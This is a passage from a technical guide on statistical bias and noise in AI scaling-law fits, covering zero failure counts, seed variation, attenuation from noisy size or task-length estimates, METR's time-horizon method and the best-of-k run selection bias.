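The usual practice of dropping models with no observed failures removes a model exactly when it looks safest. The remaining measured failure rates are therefore too high on average, which counteracts the bias from the logarithm. In the five-model example the two biases happen to nearly cancel, and the average exponent is 0.24. The sixth model, with one expected failure in 50 items, has a 36% chance of showing none. When it does fail, its measured rate is at least 1/50, its true rate, and the average logarithm corresponds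 to a rate of 0.028 instead of 0.020. When all six models are fitted and each has failed at least once, the average exponent is 0.20.

Another common choice is to replace each zero with a small number. Suppose the 256-billion-parameter model shows no failures and the other four happen to match their true rates. The exponent then depends mostly on the number chosen:

| Treatment of the zero | Fitted exponent |
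|---|---|
| Drop the model | 0.25 |
| Replace 0 with 0.01 (half a failure in 50) | 0.45 |
| Replace 0 with 0.001 | 0.78 |
| Replace 0 with 0.0001 | 1.11 |

Each additional factor of ten adds 0.33. A "negligible" constant is the worst choice because it lies far below everything else on a logarithmic axis.

Adding half a failure to every count is better justified than adding it only to the zeros. It raises the average logarithm by about 1/(2np), which offsets the shortfall of (1 − p)/(2np) and leaves an excess of 1/(2n). This excess is the same for every model, so it does not change the slope. The average exponent with 50 items is then 0.25. Adding a whole failure to every count overcorrects and gives 0.21. The half-failure rule is right only on average, and it still gives 0.45 for the data set in the table above.

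A zero in 50 items is weak evidence, because at the usual 95% level it is compatible with any true rate up to 5.8%, which is slightly above the true rate of a model a quarter of the size. The tester could instead give the safest models more items. Measuring the largest model's log rate as precisely as 400 items measure the smallest model's would take about 1,830 items.

### Evidence on how noise varies with size

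Researchers can estimate test-set noise at any model size from the scores of a single model of that size on individual test items. For failure rates, this noise follows the formula above. For loss, Ajroldi and colleagues found that the standard error from a finite test set falls as models grow and as they train on more tokens.

Ajroldi and colleagues measured seed variation only for their 50-million-parameter model. The variation was up to three times larger than at the best settings when they used a higher learning rate (bigger steps in training) or a smaller batch size (less text per step). Using one recipe for every model size can by itself make the noise differ between sizes, because the recipe may suit some sizes and not others.

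Noise that changes with model size can also shift the averages. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) finetuned small language models, training them further on a specific task. On a reading-comprehension test, the scaling exponent was 0.22 ± 0.01 when they tuned the settings separately for each size. It was 0.30 ± 0.07 when they used the largest model's standard settings for every size, because those settings made the small models perform worse.

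Comparing seed variation across studies does not show how it depends on model size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 in the loss of a 300-million-parameter model, three times the 0.0027 for the 50-million-parameter one. But the larger model trained on 200 million tokens and the smaller on 6 billion, so the difference could come from the data. Each figure also comes from just five runs. If the true variation were equal at two sizes, five runs at each could easily produce standard deviations that differ by a factor of two. The ratio would have to exceed 3.1 to be significant at the 5% level, or 2.0 with ten runs at each size.

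PolyPythias has ten runs at each of five model sizes. Benchmark accuracy was mostly consistent between seeds, and van der Wal and colleagues found only two outlying runs. Both were at the largest size, 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. If larger models are more prone to such spikes, variation between seeds will rise with size because of a few bad runs rather than a wider spread among all runs.

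*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) reports that larger models diverged (their training broke down) more often than smaller ones when the same share of meaningless tokens was inserted into the training data. The models ranged from 472 million to 5.2 billion parameters. Depth affected how often models diverged much more than width did. A 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs even when only 5% of the data was noise. The experiment used the most destabilising kind of noise the researchers had found, so the results show how training can fail under stress and don't estimate how often it fails on ordinary data.

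Test-set noise and seed noise can therefore move in opposite directions. For R training runs per size, each tested on the same number n of independently drawn items, the variance of the average score is roughly

seed variance / R + item variance / (R·n)

If the runs share one test set, the second term shrinks more slowly with R, because some questions are hard for every copy of the model. In pretraining loss, the item variance falls with model size, while the seed variance may rise. Which is larger depends on the test. Suppose that in the five-model example seeds change the true failure rate by 20% at every size. The total noise in the log rate then rises with model size from 0.23 to 0.32 if the test has 400 items, but stays between 0.20 and 0.21 if it has 10,000, because little sampling noise remains.

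In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, a paper mainly about bias in parabola fits, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found "no strong evidence" that noise varies by compute budget, which appears to differ from Ajroldi and colleagues' conclusion. They fitted the Chinchilla form to six published sets of training runs, removed outliers, and tested whether the spread of the residuals changed with budget.

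The two findings are compatible. The residuals had standard deviations of roughly 0.01 to 0.05, while Ajroldi and colleagues' sampling noise was about 0.0006, so even a large change in sampling noise would not show up in the residuals. Residuals also include any misfit of the curve, and removing outliers discards the bad runs that may be the main way noise grows. Some budgets may have had as few as six runs, too few to rule out a twofold difference in noise. Constant noise is a reasonable working assumption for loss, but these tests do not establish it.

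For loss, it matters little whether the fit uses raw or log values. Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the original Chinchilla runs both ways and obtained a data exponent of 0.459 with raw loss and 0.443 with log loss. The model-size exponent barely changed.

The most detailed evidence on accuracy is older. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues pretrained five sizes of BERT, an early language model, with ten seeds each, and finetuned every copy five times. They then measured how much of the variance in whether a model answers a given item correctly came from finetuning and how much from pretraining. From the smallest size to the largest, the finetuning variance rose from 0.036 to 0.043, and the pretraining variance fell from 0.017 to 0.007.

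To get these figures, Zhong and colleagues subtracted leftover finetuning variance, a correction that is easy to forget. Averaging five finetuning runs still leaves a fifth of the finetuning variance, so the variance of these averages across pretraining seeds overstates the pretraining variance. For the largest model the excess is 0.043/5, or about 0.009, which is more than the pretraining variance itself.

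The two trends almost cancel in overall accuracy, whose standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points at every size. If seeds flipped each of the 9,815 test answers independently, the item-level variances would imply a standard deviation of about 0.23 points for both the smallest and the largest model, consistent with the observed range. But the error rate fell from about 26% to 16% as model size increased, so the same absolute noise grew from 0.9% to 1.4% of the error rate, which makes the noise larger for bigger models after taking logs.

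Seed variation was small in that study, but it isn't always. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between finetuning runs on a 1,000-item benchmark was about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight seeds varied greatly in accuracy on most benchmarks, even when only the starting parameters differed, but their perplexity (a rescaled form of loss) was fairly stable. Seed noise measured on one metric is therefore a poor estimate of seed noise on another.

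How much does such noise move an exponent? Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained translation models on five different samples of the data at each of three small data sizes, and found that the loss varied by up to 2%. They then simulated 2% noise at every data size and refitted their law, which has the form

L(D) = α·(1/D + C)^p

The exponent p was about 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.02. With the same noise, the slope of a straight-line fit on log-log axes to ten data sizes, each double the last, would have a standard deviation of only about 0.003. Most of the uncertainty evidently comes from having to estimate C, the limit set by the model's size, from the same points. The simulation probably overstates the noise at large data sizes, since Bansal and colleagues expected variation to shrink with more data. It also concerns data size, so it does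 not directly show how noise depends on the number of parameters.

### Weighted and likelihood fits

Weighted least squares gives noisier points less influence. Each model gets a weight w = 1/v, and the slope becomes

slope = Σw(X − X̄)(Y − Ȳ) / Σw(X − X̄)²

where the bars now stand for weighted averages. In the five-model example with 400 items, this reduces the standard error of the exponent from 0.043 to 0.039, about the same gain as testing every model on 480 items. In the earlier case where the largest model fails 12 items instead of 16, the weighted exponent is 0.28 instead of 0.29.

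Weights calculated from the measured rates bias the fit. A model that happens to fail rarely seems to have a very noisy log rate and gets a low weight, while one that happens to fail often gets a high weight. This roughly reverses the bias from the logarithm instead of removing it. Calculating the weights from the fitted curve, and repeating the fit until the weights stop changing, avoids this problem, but the original logarithm bias remains and the fit still cannot use a measured rate of zero.

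A likelihood fit avoids logs of the data altogether. If k is the number of failures in n items, the tester chooses A and α to maximise

Σ [k·ln p(N) + (n − k)·ln(1 − p(N))], where p(N) = A·N^(−α)

The logarithm now applies to the predicted rate, which is never zero. A model with no failures contributes n·ln(1 − p(N)) to the log-likelihood, which favours low rates but only mildly. In the data set where the largest of the five models shows no failures in 50 items, the fitted exponent is 0.36, between the 0.25 from dropping that model and the 0.45 from giving it half a failure. The same method can account for a grader's false alarms and missed failures by replacing p(N) with the rate the grader would report.

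The economists João Santos Silva and Silvana Tenreyro made a more general argument in 2006, about equations that relate trade between countries to their size and distance. When the relative noise depends on the explanatory variable, a regression on logs gives the wrong exponent even with unlimited data. They recommended fitting the curve on the original scale with a Poisson likelihood, which solves

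Σ(y − ŷ) = 0 and Σ X·(y − ŷ) = 0

Here ŷ is the fitted value. These equations require only that the curve is right on average, so the method also works for quantities that are not counts, and zeros need no special treatment. The weighting suits noise whose variance is proportional to the mean, as is nearly the case for a low failure rate. This weighting is a compromise between those of a log fit and a direct fit to the raw values.

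Neither likelihood corrects the error bars for seed variation. If seeds change the failure rates in the five-model example by 20%, a binomial fit with 400 items still gives a standard error of about 0.039, but the true one is about 0.064. The binomial fit's weights no longer help, since ordinary least squares has a standard error of 0.063. Adding a term for variation between models fixes this in principle. But with only one training run at each size, that term can only be estimated from how far the points lie from the curve, and a curve with the wrong shape also produces such gaps.

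### Resampling at two levels

Averaging repeated finetuning runs can make an estimate look more precise than it is when all the runs start from the same pretrained model. If pretraining seeds contribute a variance P and finetuning seeds a variance F, the average of T finetuning runs has variance P + F/T. A bootstrap that treats the runs as independent gives a variance of (P + F)/T. With five runs and P equal to F, the bootstrap understates the standard error by a factor of 1.7.

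Ivgi and colleagues had only one pretrained model at each size, which they finetuned five times. They used a two-level bootstrap that redraws the model sizes and then redraws the finetuning runs for each size drawn. They fitted a line to each of 1,000 resampled data sets and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The intervals were considerably wider than those from the simple bootstrap.

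The procedure never resamples pretraining seeds. Instead, it uses the scatter between sizes, which also includes any bend in the true relationship. With few sizes, the resampled data sets differ a great deal from the original. If a researcher draws five sizes from five with replacement, the largest is missing from 33% of the resampled data sets, and all five appear in only 4% of them.

With several pretraining runs at each size, researchers can use a better bootstrap, which keeps every size, resamples the pretraining runs within it, and then resamples the finetuning runs within each of those. This never applies noise from one size to another, so it needs no assumption about how noise varies with size. But a bootstrap from R runs captures on average only (R − 1)/R of the variance between them, which is 80% with five runs, 50% with two and 0% with one. Researchers can often afford only one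 run at the largest sizes, so they have to estimate seed variation there from smaller models.

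## Errors in the quantity on the horizontal axis

Once researchers agree on whether to include the output layer, a developer can get a model's exact parameter count from its configuration. Many trends have a less certain quantity on the horizontal axis. Outsiders have to guess a closed model's training compute from what its developer has disclosed. Other plots use a benchmark score or a capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Studies of which tasks AI systems can do often rank the tasks by how long they take a person, which varies widely from person to person.

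Random error on the horizontal axis usually makes a fitted slope too shallow, and testing more models does not correct the bias. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem. The slope is still right on average when the random error is only on the vertical axis, though it is less certain.

### Attenuation

Suppose the true relationship is Y = a + bX + e, where X is the log of a model's true size and e is noise in the measurement. The researcher doesn't know X and records W = X + u instead, where the error u averages zero and is unrelated to both X and e. With many models, the least-squares slope is the covariance of W and Y divided by the variance of W. The error adds nothing to the covariance, which remains b·var(X), but it adds var(u) to the variance, so

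fitted slope = b · var(X) / (var(X) + var(u))

This flattening is called attenuation. The models with the largest recorded sizes tend to be ones whose sizes the researcher overestimated, so their failure rates are those of somewhat smaller models.

In the five-model example, the log sizes measured in doublings are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which have a variance of 8. If the recorded sizes are typically off by a factor of 2 (one standard deviation), the error variance is 1 and the fitted exponent falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × 8/9, or 0.22. If they are off by a factor of 4, the error variance is 4 and the fitted exponent is 0.17. The forecast failure rate for the sixth model rises from 0.020 to 0.023 with the factor-of-2 error and to 0.032 with the factor-of-4 error.

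The formula gives the value the fitted exponent approaches as the number of models grows. With five models and normally distributed errors in log size, the average fitted exponents are 0.24 and 0.20. Adding more models over the same range therefore moves the average further from the true exponent, while the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

More accurate size estimates or a wider range of sizes would reduce the bias. If the researcher had equal numbers of models with 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters, the variance of log size would be 8/3, and the factor-of-2 error would reduce the estimated exponent to 0.18.

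A flattened line is still the right one for predicting the failure rate of another model from the same population, if the researcher has estimated that model's size just as badly. It gives misleading predictions for a developer who is planning a larger model and knows exactly how large it will be.

### Berkson and correlated errors

The attenuation formula assumes classical error, in which the recorded value scatters around the true one. In Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, the true value scatters around an assigned one. A catalogue might list many models as "7B", for example, although their exact parameter counts differ. The true log size is then X = W + u, with u unrelated to the label W, and substituting this into the line gives

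Y = a + bW + (bu + e)

The slope is still b. The error only adds to the vertical noise, so a straight-line fit is less precise but unbiased.

When an expert's guesses scatter more widely than the true values, their errors behave like classical error. A cautious expert who pulls uncertain cases towards a typical value makes errors closer to Berkson error, and correcting such guesses for attenuation would make the slope too steep.

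Berkson error biases curves. Suppose the chance that an AI system completes a task falls along an S-shaped curve as the task gets longer. If true task lengths scatter symmetrically around their labels, the average curve is flatter than the curve for any exact length. It still crosses 50% at the same length, but it crosses 80% at a shorter one.

Errors that affect both axes together can do more damage than either kind. The fitted slope becomes

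[b·var(X) + cov(u, e)] / (var(X) + var(u))

which need not be zero when b is zero. Suppose a group of models are all equally capable and each takes two benchmarks with equal, independent noise. A researcher plots the first score against the average of the two. A model that gets lucky on the first benchmark moves up and to the right, and the expected result is a line with a slope of 1 and a correlation of 0.71, although the models do not differ at all. With ten benchmarks in the average, the slope is still 1 and the correlation is 0.32. The remedy is to leave the plotted benchmark out of the index.

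Inferring task difficulty from AI results carries a similar risk. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty and model ability together from the models' answers. It finds that difficulty rises linearly with the log of human completion time, and uses this relationship to infer human times for untimed benchmarks. If researchers then use the same answers to estimate how a model's success depends on the inferred times, a chance failure makes a task look both longer and harder.

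### Correcting the slope

Correcting for attenuation generally requires information about the errors beyond the plotted points, because a shallow line with exact sizes and a steep line with noisy sizes can produce the same scatter. If the error variance is known, the simplest correction is to divide the fitted slope by var(X)/(var(X) + var(u)).

Deming regression needs only the ratio δ of the vertical error variance to the horizontal one. It minimises the distance from the points to the line in both directions, each scaled by its error. With s_xx and s_yy for the variances of the recorded values and s_xy for their covariance, the slope is

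[s_yy − δ·s_xx + √((s_yy − δ·s_xx)² + 4δ·s_xy²)] / (2·s_xy)

The vertical error has to include everything that moves points off the line, and it is easy to leave a source out. In the five-model example with factor-of-2 size errors and 400 test items, the formula recovers 0.25 when δ is correct. If training variation also changes the failure rates by 20% and the researcher counts only sampling noise, the formula gives 0.27.

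Ordinary least squares treats all the scatter as vertical. Swapping the axes, so that the researcher predicts log size from log failure rate, treats it all as horizontal. In the same example without training variation, the first fit gives an exponent of 0.22 and the second gives 0.28 when converted back to the original axes. Noise in the sizes flattens the first line. Noise in the failure rates flattens the second, which makes it too steep after conversion. If the errors on the two axes are independent, the true slope lies between the two estimates, at least with enough data. The ratio of the smaller slope to the larger is R², so the gap widens as the points scatter more.

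Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, also works for curves that have no convenient formula. The researcher adds increasing amounts of extra random error to the horizontal values and refits the curve each time. The trend in the results then indicates what the fit would have been with no error. In the five-model example, the exponent is 0.222 with the existing factor-of-2 error, 0.200 after doubling the error variance, and 0.182 after tripling it. Extending this trend back to zero error gives 0.25 with the correct curve and 0.242 with a straight line.

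SIMEX requires knowing how large the existing error is, and getting this wrong matters more than the choice of curve. If the sizes are off by a factor of 4 and the researcher assumes a factor of 2, even the correct type of curve only raises the exponent from 0.17 to 0.18.

Latent-variable models treat the true horizontal values as unknowns and estimate them along with the curve. The error variance can differ between points, but these models require an assumed distribution for the true values and a value for the error variance, ideally estimated from repeated measurements.

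### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known AI measure with an uncertain horizontal axis is the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long it takes the AI.

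METR's suite of early 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and records the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable timings and relies on an expert's value, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each AI system attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

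p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time, p(t) is the chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for p = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h·(1/4)^(1/β). Both horizons therefore come from h and β, and anything that flattens the curve widens the gap between them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope in the original study at about 0.6 per doubling of task length, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

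METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates, which are exact, so this second fit has no attenuation. But errors in the human times can bias each horizon estimated in the first fit, and if the bias differs between weak and strong models, it changes the trend.

### Noise in the human times

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR's Alexander Barry estimated the noise in task lengths from tasks that several people had completed and tasks that had both an expert estimate and real timings. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. One standard deviation of the noise is a factor of 2.2 for a single attempt, 1.5 for the average of four attempts, and nearly 3 for an expert estimate.

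How much this matters depends on the range of task lengths. If every length were an expert's guess and the tasks were spread evenly over a factor of 10,000 on a log scale, the errors would flatten a straight line by 13%, according to the attenuation formula. If the tasks ranged only from 1 to 16 hours, the same errors would flatten it by 63%. These figures only illustrate the effect of the range, because METR's curves aren't straight lines and most of its task lengths aren't guesses. Long tasks are less certain, however. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are fewer of them and that their lengths are more often guesses.

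Barry expected the noise to lower 80% horizons in general and to raise 50% horizons for the strongest models. Noise flattens the fitted curve, which pivots around a point somewhere in the middle of the informative data. Suppose a system's true horizons are 8 hours at 50% and 1.6 hours at 80%, and noise flattens its curve by a fifth around a pivot at 3 hours. The fitted horizons are then 10.2 hours at 50% and 1.4 hours at 80%. The effect on the 50% horizon is largest when it lies near the end of the task range, because there are few longer tasks to keep the fitted curve low.

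An unrelated mistake in METR's fitting code had produced the same pattern. Until March 2026, the code penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Barry reports that the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

To estimate the effect of timing noise, Barry used SIMEX. He created 200 data sets at each level of added noise, fitted an exponential curve to the resulting horizons and extended it back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, the 50% horizon fell by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and the 80% horizon rose by 9%. The 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 barely changed.

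The correction is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the Opus 4.6 horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Barry could not rule out any true reduction from zero to 60%. As a cruder check, he capped all task lengths at 8 hours, which reduced recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. SIMEX also depends on the assumed form of the noise. Barry assumed lognormal noise, but an outside analysis of METR's raw timings found more extreme values than a lognormal distribution would produce.

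Some timing error is systematic. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages because, as Thomas Kwa explained in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But a person giving up after five hours is still some evidence that the task takes longer than that. When ErnestScribbler included such attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), horizons rose by 28–47%. This change is about as large as Barry's SIMEX correction for Opus 4.6, but in the opposite direction. Accounting for random uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%.

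The doubling time of the trend moved by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis. A bias that multiplies all horizons by the same factor cannot change it, and horizons have grown so much since 2019 that a modest bias in the longest ones changes it little. Barry's 36% correction for Opus 4.6 is about two-thirds of one doubling. The same error matters much more for a trend measured over only a year or two. Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a consistent error in the guessed lengths of long tasks could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler describes another possible bias, which can't be tested with the published data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, their times would understate the difficulty of those tasks and distort the doubling time itself.

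### The shape of the success curve

AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks. METR's logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them make the whole curve shallower. Barry showed this by changing the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

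He then tried other reasonable fits, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, smooth curves with no fixed formula, and a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models. For recent models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of the changes stayed within METR's confidence intervals, which are wide (the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours). The shared-slope curve predicted held-out task families best, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

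The choice of tasks affects the estimated horizon at least as much as the choice of curve. When Barry used only the private tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, mainly because the model had done well on a few public tasks. He considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with log human time. Using results from 26 AI systems, they estimated how hard each task is for AI with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly linearly with log human time. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their fits predicted held-out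 results better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all twelve measures, with the largest gains for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that their estimates of general AI ability, suitably rescaled, match METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The horizons from their improved fit match METR's less closely. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of relative ability even where the conversion into human hours is poor. However, Nguyen and Fithian treat the recorded human times as accurate, so their method does not remove attenuation.

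Even perfectly measured human times would not predict AI success exactly, because tasks of equal length differ in how hard they are for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 80% horizon is therefore ambiguous, as Moss (2026) described in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. It could mean the length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a task picked at random. The second length is shorter, because unusually hard tasks pull the average success rate down.

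Moss's model gave about 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 by the second for what was apparently Claude Opus 4.5, compared with METR's 42. Moss thought METR's figure roughly matched the first definition, but a METR researcher replied that it is closer to the second, because the fit pools all tasks of a given length. Barry also favoured the second definition, but the 80% horizons of recent systems in his own model were about twice as long as METR's, so the definition alone evidently does not determine the estimate.

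### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

The original suite had about 170 tasks, and critics pointed out in late 2025 that only 14 of them took people between one and four hours. The best models' horizons were in that range for much of the year, so one or two extra successes could raise a horizon noticeably. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, but its 50% horizon was just under an hour because it failed all six tasks that took between two and four hours. Developers could also have trained on similar tasks, deliberately or not, because the topics were public.

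The critics also reproduced the exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy and a fixed slope, without using data on which tasks the model had solved. METR uses nearly the same shortcut for benchmarks that publish only an overall score. If tasks are spread evenly in log time, overall accuracy almost determines the 50% horizon, so this agreement is expected. But it means the trend provides little evidence that models fail on the tasks that take people longest.

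Other evidence for that link comes from individual tasks. One reply to the critics removed the very short tasks and refitted a straight line of average success against log human time. The slope hardly changed, from −0.072 to −0.076 per doubling, while R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51. A narrower range is expected to lower R², but attenuation should also have flattened the line. It didn't, which is mildly reassuring about the timing errors. The comparison isn't clean, though, because success rates near 100% on the shortest tasks also flatten the full-range line.

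Defenders added that many different success curves produce an exponential trend, and that the trend is based on six years of models, not on 14 tasks. Kwa also considers the rate of growth well supported, but says he doesn't know whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, published as 4 hours 49 minutes, is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The small number of long tasks is a strong objection to ranking models by their horizons, but a much weaker objection to the long-run trend.

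### The task suite of November 2026

METR enlarged the task suite in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, but its announcement (2026) already said that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model's horizon is longer than nearly all the tasks, estimating it means extrapolating the fitted curve, and this is where timing noise and the choice of curve affect the estimate most.

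In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with new tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these include tasks that are more open-ended and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite.

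Longer tasks should bring the strongest models' 50% points back within the range of the data, which makes the result less sensitive to the shape of the curve, but they do not remove attenuation. Timing several people on a task of many days is expensive, so the lengths of these tasks, which supply the new information, are likely to be estimated rather than measured repeatedly. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising with log human time beyond the current range. If it flattened again, horizons would jump without much improvement in ability, and if it rose steeply, they would grow slowly even while ability kept improving.

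The open-ended tasks add error on the vertical axis, because someone has to judge whether the model succeeded. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A logistic fit can't estimate a 50% horizon when every attempt fails.

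## Choosing which checkpoints and training runs to plot

Before fitting a scaling law, a researcher has to decide which models to plot. One project can produce hundreds of candidates, including repeated runs at the same size, runs with different settings and dozens of checkpoints from each run. Even with accurate measurements, the fitted line will be wrong if the plotted models are luckier, better tuned or more fully trained at some sizes than at others.

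### Keeping the best of several runs

Small models are cheap, so a researcher may train several at each small size and plot the best, but train only one large model. The lowest of several noisy results is below their average even when the runs differ only by chance. If k results vary independently around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, and the variation is normal, the lowest one is on average

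μ − c·σ

where c is 0.56 for two results, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

In the five-model example, suppose the tester tests ten copies of the smallest model but only one copy at each other size, and plots the lowest failure rate at each size. With no training variation, the ten copies are equally good, but their lowest measured rate averages about 0.13 instead of 0.16. If the other four models match their true rates, the fitted exponent falls from 0.25 to 0.22. If seeds also change the failure rate by 20%, the lowest rate is about 0.11 and the exponent is 0.20. The forecast for the sixth model is then 0.025 instead of 0.020. If the number of copies instead falls gradually with model size, from ten to five, three, two and one, the exponent is 0.19.

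Retesting the winner on new items removes only the part of its lead that came from lucky test items. In the case with 20% seed variation, about three-quarters of the lead would remain, because the winner does fail less often than a typical model of its size. Using the same number of tries at every size doesn't fully solve the problem either. With ten tries at all five sizes, the exponent is about 0.28, because the log rates of the larger models are noisier and their minimum falls further below the average.

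The simplest remedy is to plot the average of all runs at each size. A researcher who specifically wants the best of k runs can calculate it for the same k everywhere. If the n results at one size, sorted from lowest to highest, are y₁ to yₙ, the expected lowest of k runs drawn from them is

Σ yᵢ · C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Setting k = 1 gives the ordinary average. The bias is the same one that comes from reporting a probe's best layer, and it also affects testers who report only the most successful of several attack prompts, although their failure rates come out too high.

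### Tuning small models

When runs differ in hyperparameters such as the learning rate and batch size, the best run is usually the right one to plot. Developers choose these settings before training, and a scaling law is normally meant to describe models with good settings. If developers try too few settings, however, even the best run may perform worse than a well-tuned model would.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how many hyperparameter configurations are needed at each model size to fit an accurate scaling law. They fitted scaling laws to language models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. At each of the four sizes used for fitting, they trained more than 800 models with randomly chosen values of seven hyperparameters. With only 4 of these configurations per size, no scaling law was visible.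 With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

The figure of 256 tries applies to random search over very wide ranges, such as a learning rate anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.1. A developer who starts from published settings would probably need far fewer.

Small models were also harder to tune than large ones over the same ranges. The share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues explain this by the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter, γ, which fell to about one as models grew. Near the best settings, the extra loss grows with the square of the distance from them. The share of random configurations whose extra loss is below d is therefore proportional to d^(γ/2). The best of M configurations should be about where this share equals 1/M,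 so

expected extra loss ∝ M^(−2/γ)

Ten times as many runs reduce the extra loss tenfold if two hyperparameters matter (γ = 2) and a hundredfold if only one does (γ = 1). Matching the extra loss from 100 runs with γ = 2 takes about 14 runs with γ = 1 and about 860 with γ = 3.

This formula assumes that a configuration gives the same loss every time. When loss varies randomly between runs, the lowest of many losses can fall below the average loss of even the best configuration, which is the best-of-many bias again. Retraining the winning configuration with a few new seeds would show how much of its advantage was due to chance.

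The formula still suggests using most tuning runs on small models. Lourie and colleagues allocate the runs by combining the formula with each model size's influence on the forecast. Running many small models is feasible because they also train on less data, which further reduces the compute each run needs. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

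Poor tuning of small models makes a scaling law too steep. The small models' losses are too high while the large models' losses are nearly right, so the fit overstates the benefit of size and the forecast is too optimistic. Suppose poor settings raise the failure rates in the five-model example by 40% for the smallest model, by 20%, 10% and 5% for the next three, and not at all for the largest. The exponent rises to 0.31, and the forecast for the sixth model falls from 0.020 to 0.017. Ivgi and colleagues also got a larger exponent when they used the largest model's settings at every size.

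The tilt reverses if a team tunes only its small models and reuses their settings for large ones. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the best learning rate was 0.004 for a model with 12 million parameters and 0.001 for one with a billion. A close fit doesn't show that the models were well tuned. When Li and colleagues fitted a law to models that all used a rate of 0.001, the fitting error was lower than when they chose the best rate for each model.

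A forecast for a larger model is a better check. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, a power law with a floor extrapolated well when the researchers had tuned the hyperparameters for each model size and poorly when they had not.

### Many checkpoints from one run

A training run can supply dozens of checkpoints at almost no extra cost, but they share the run's random variation, so they are not independent measurements. Suppose a researcher averages m checkpoints from late in a run, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is

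σ²·[1 + (m − 1)·ρ] / m

The checkpoints are therefore worth only m/[1 + (m − 1)·ρ] independent measurements. With ρ = 0.9, twenty checkpoints are worth 1.1.

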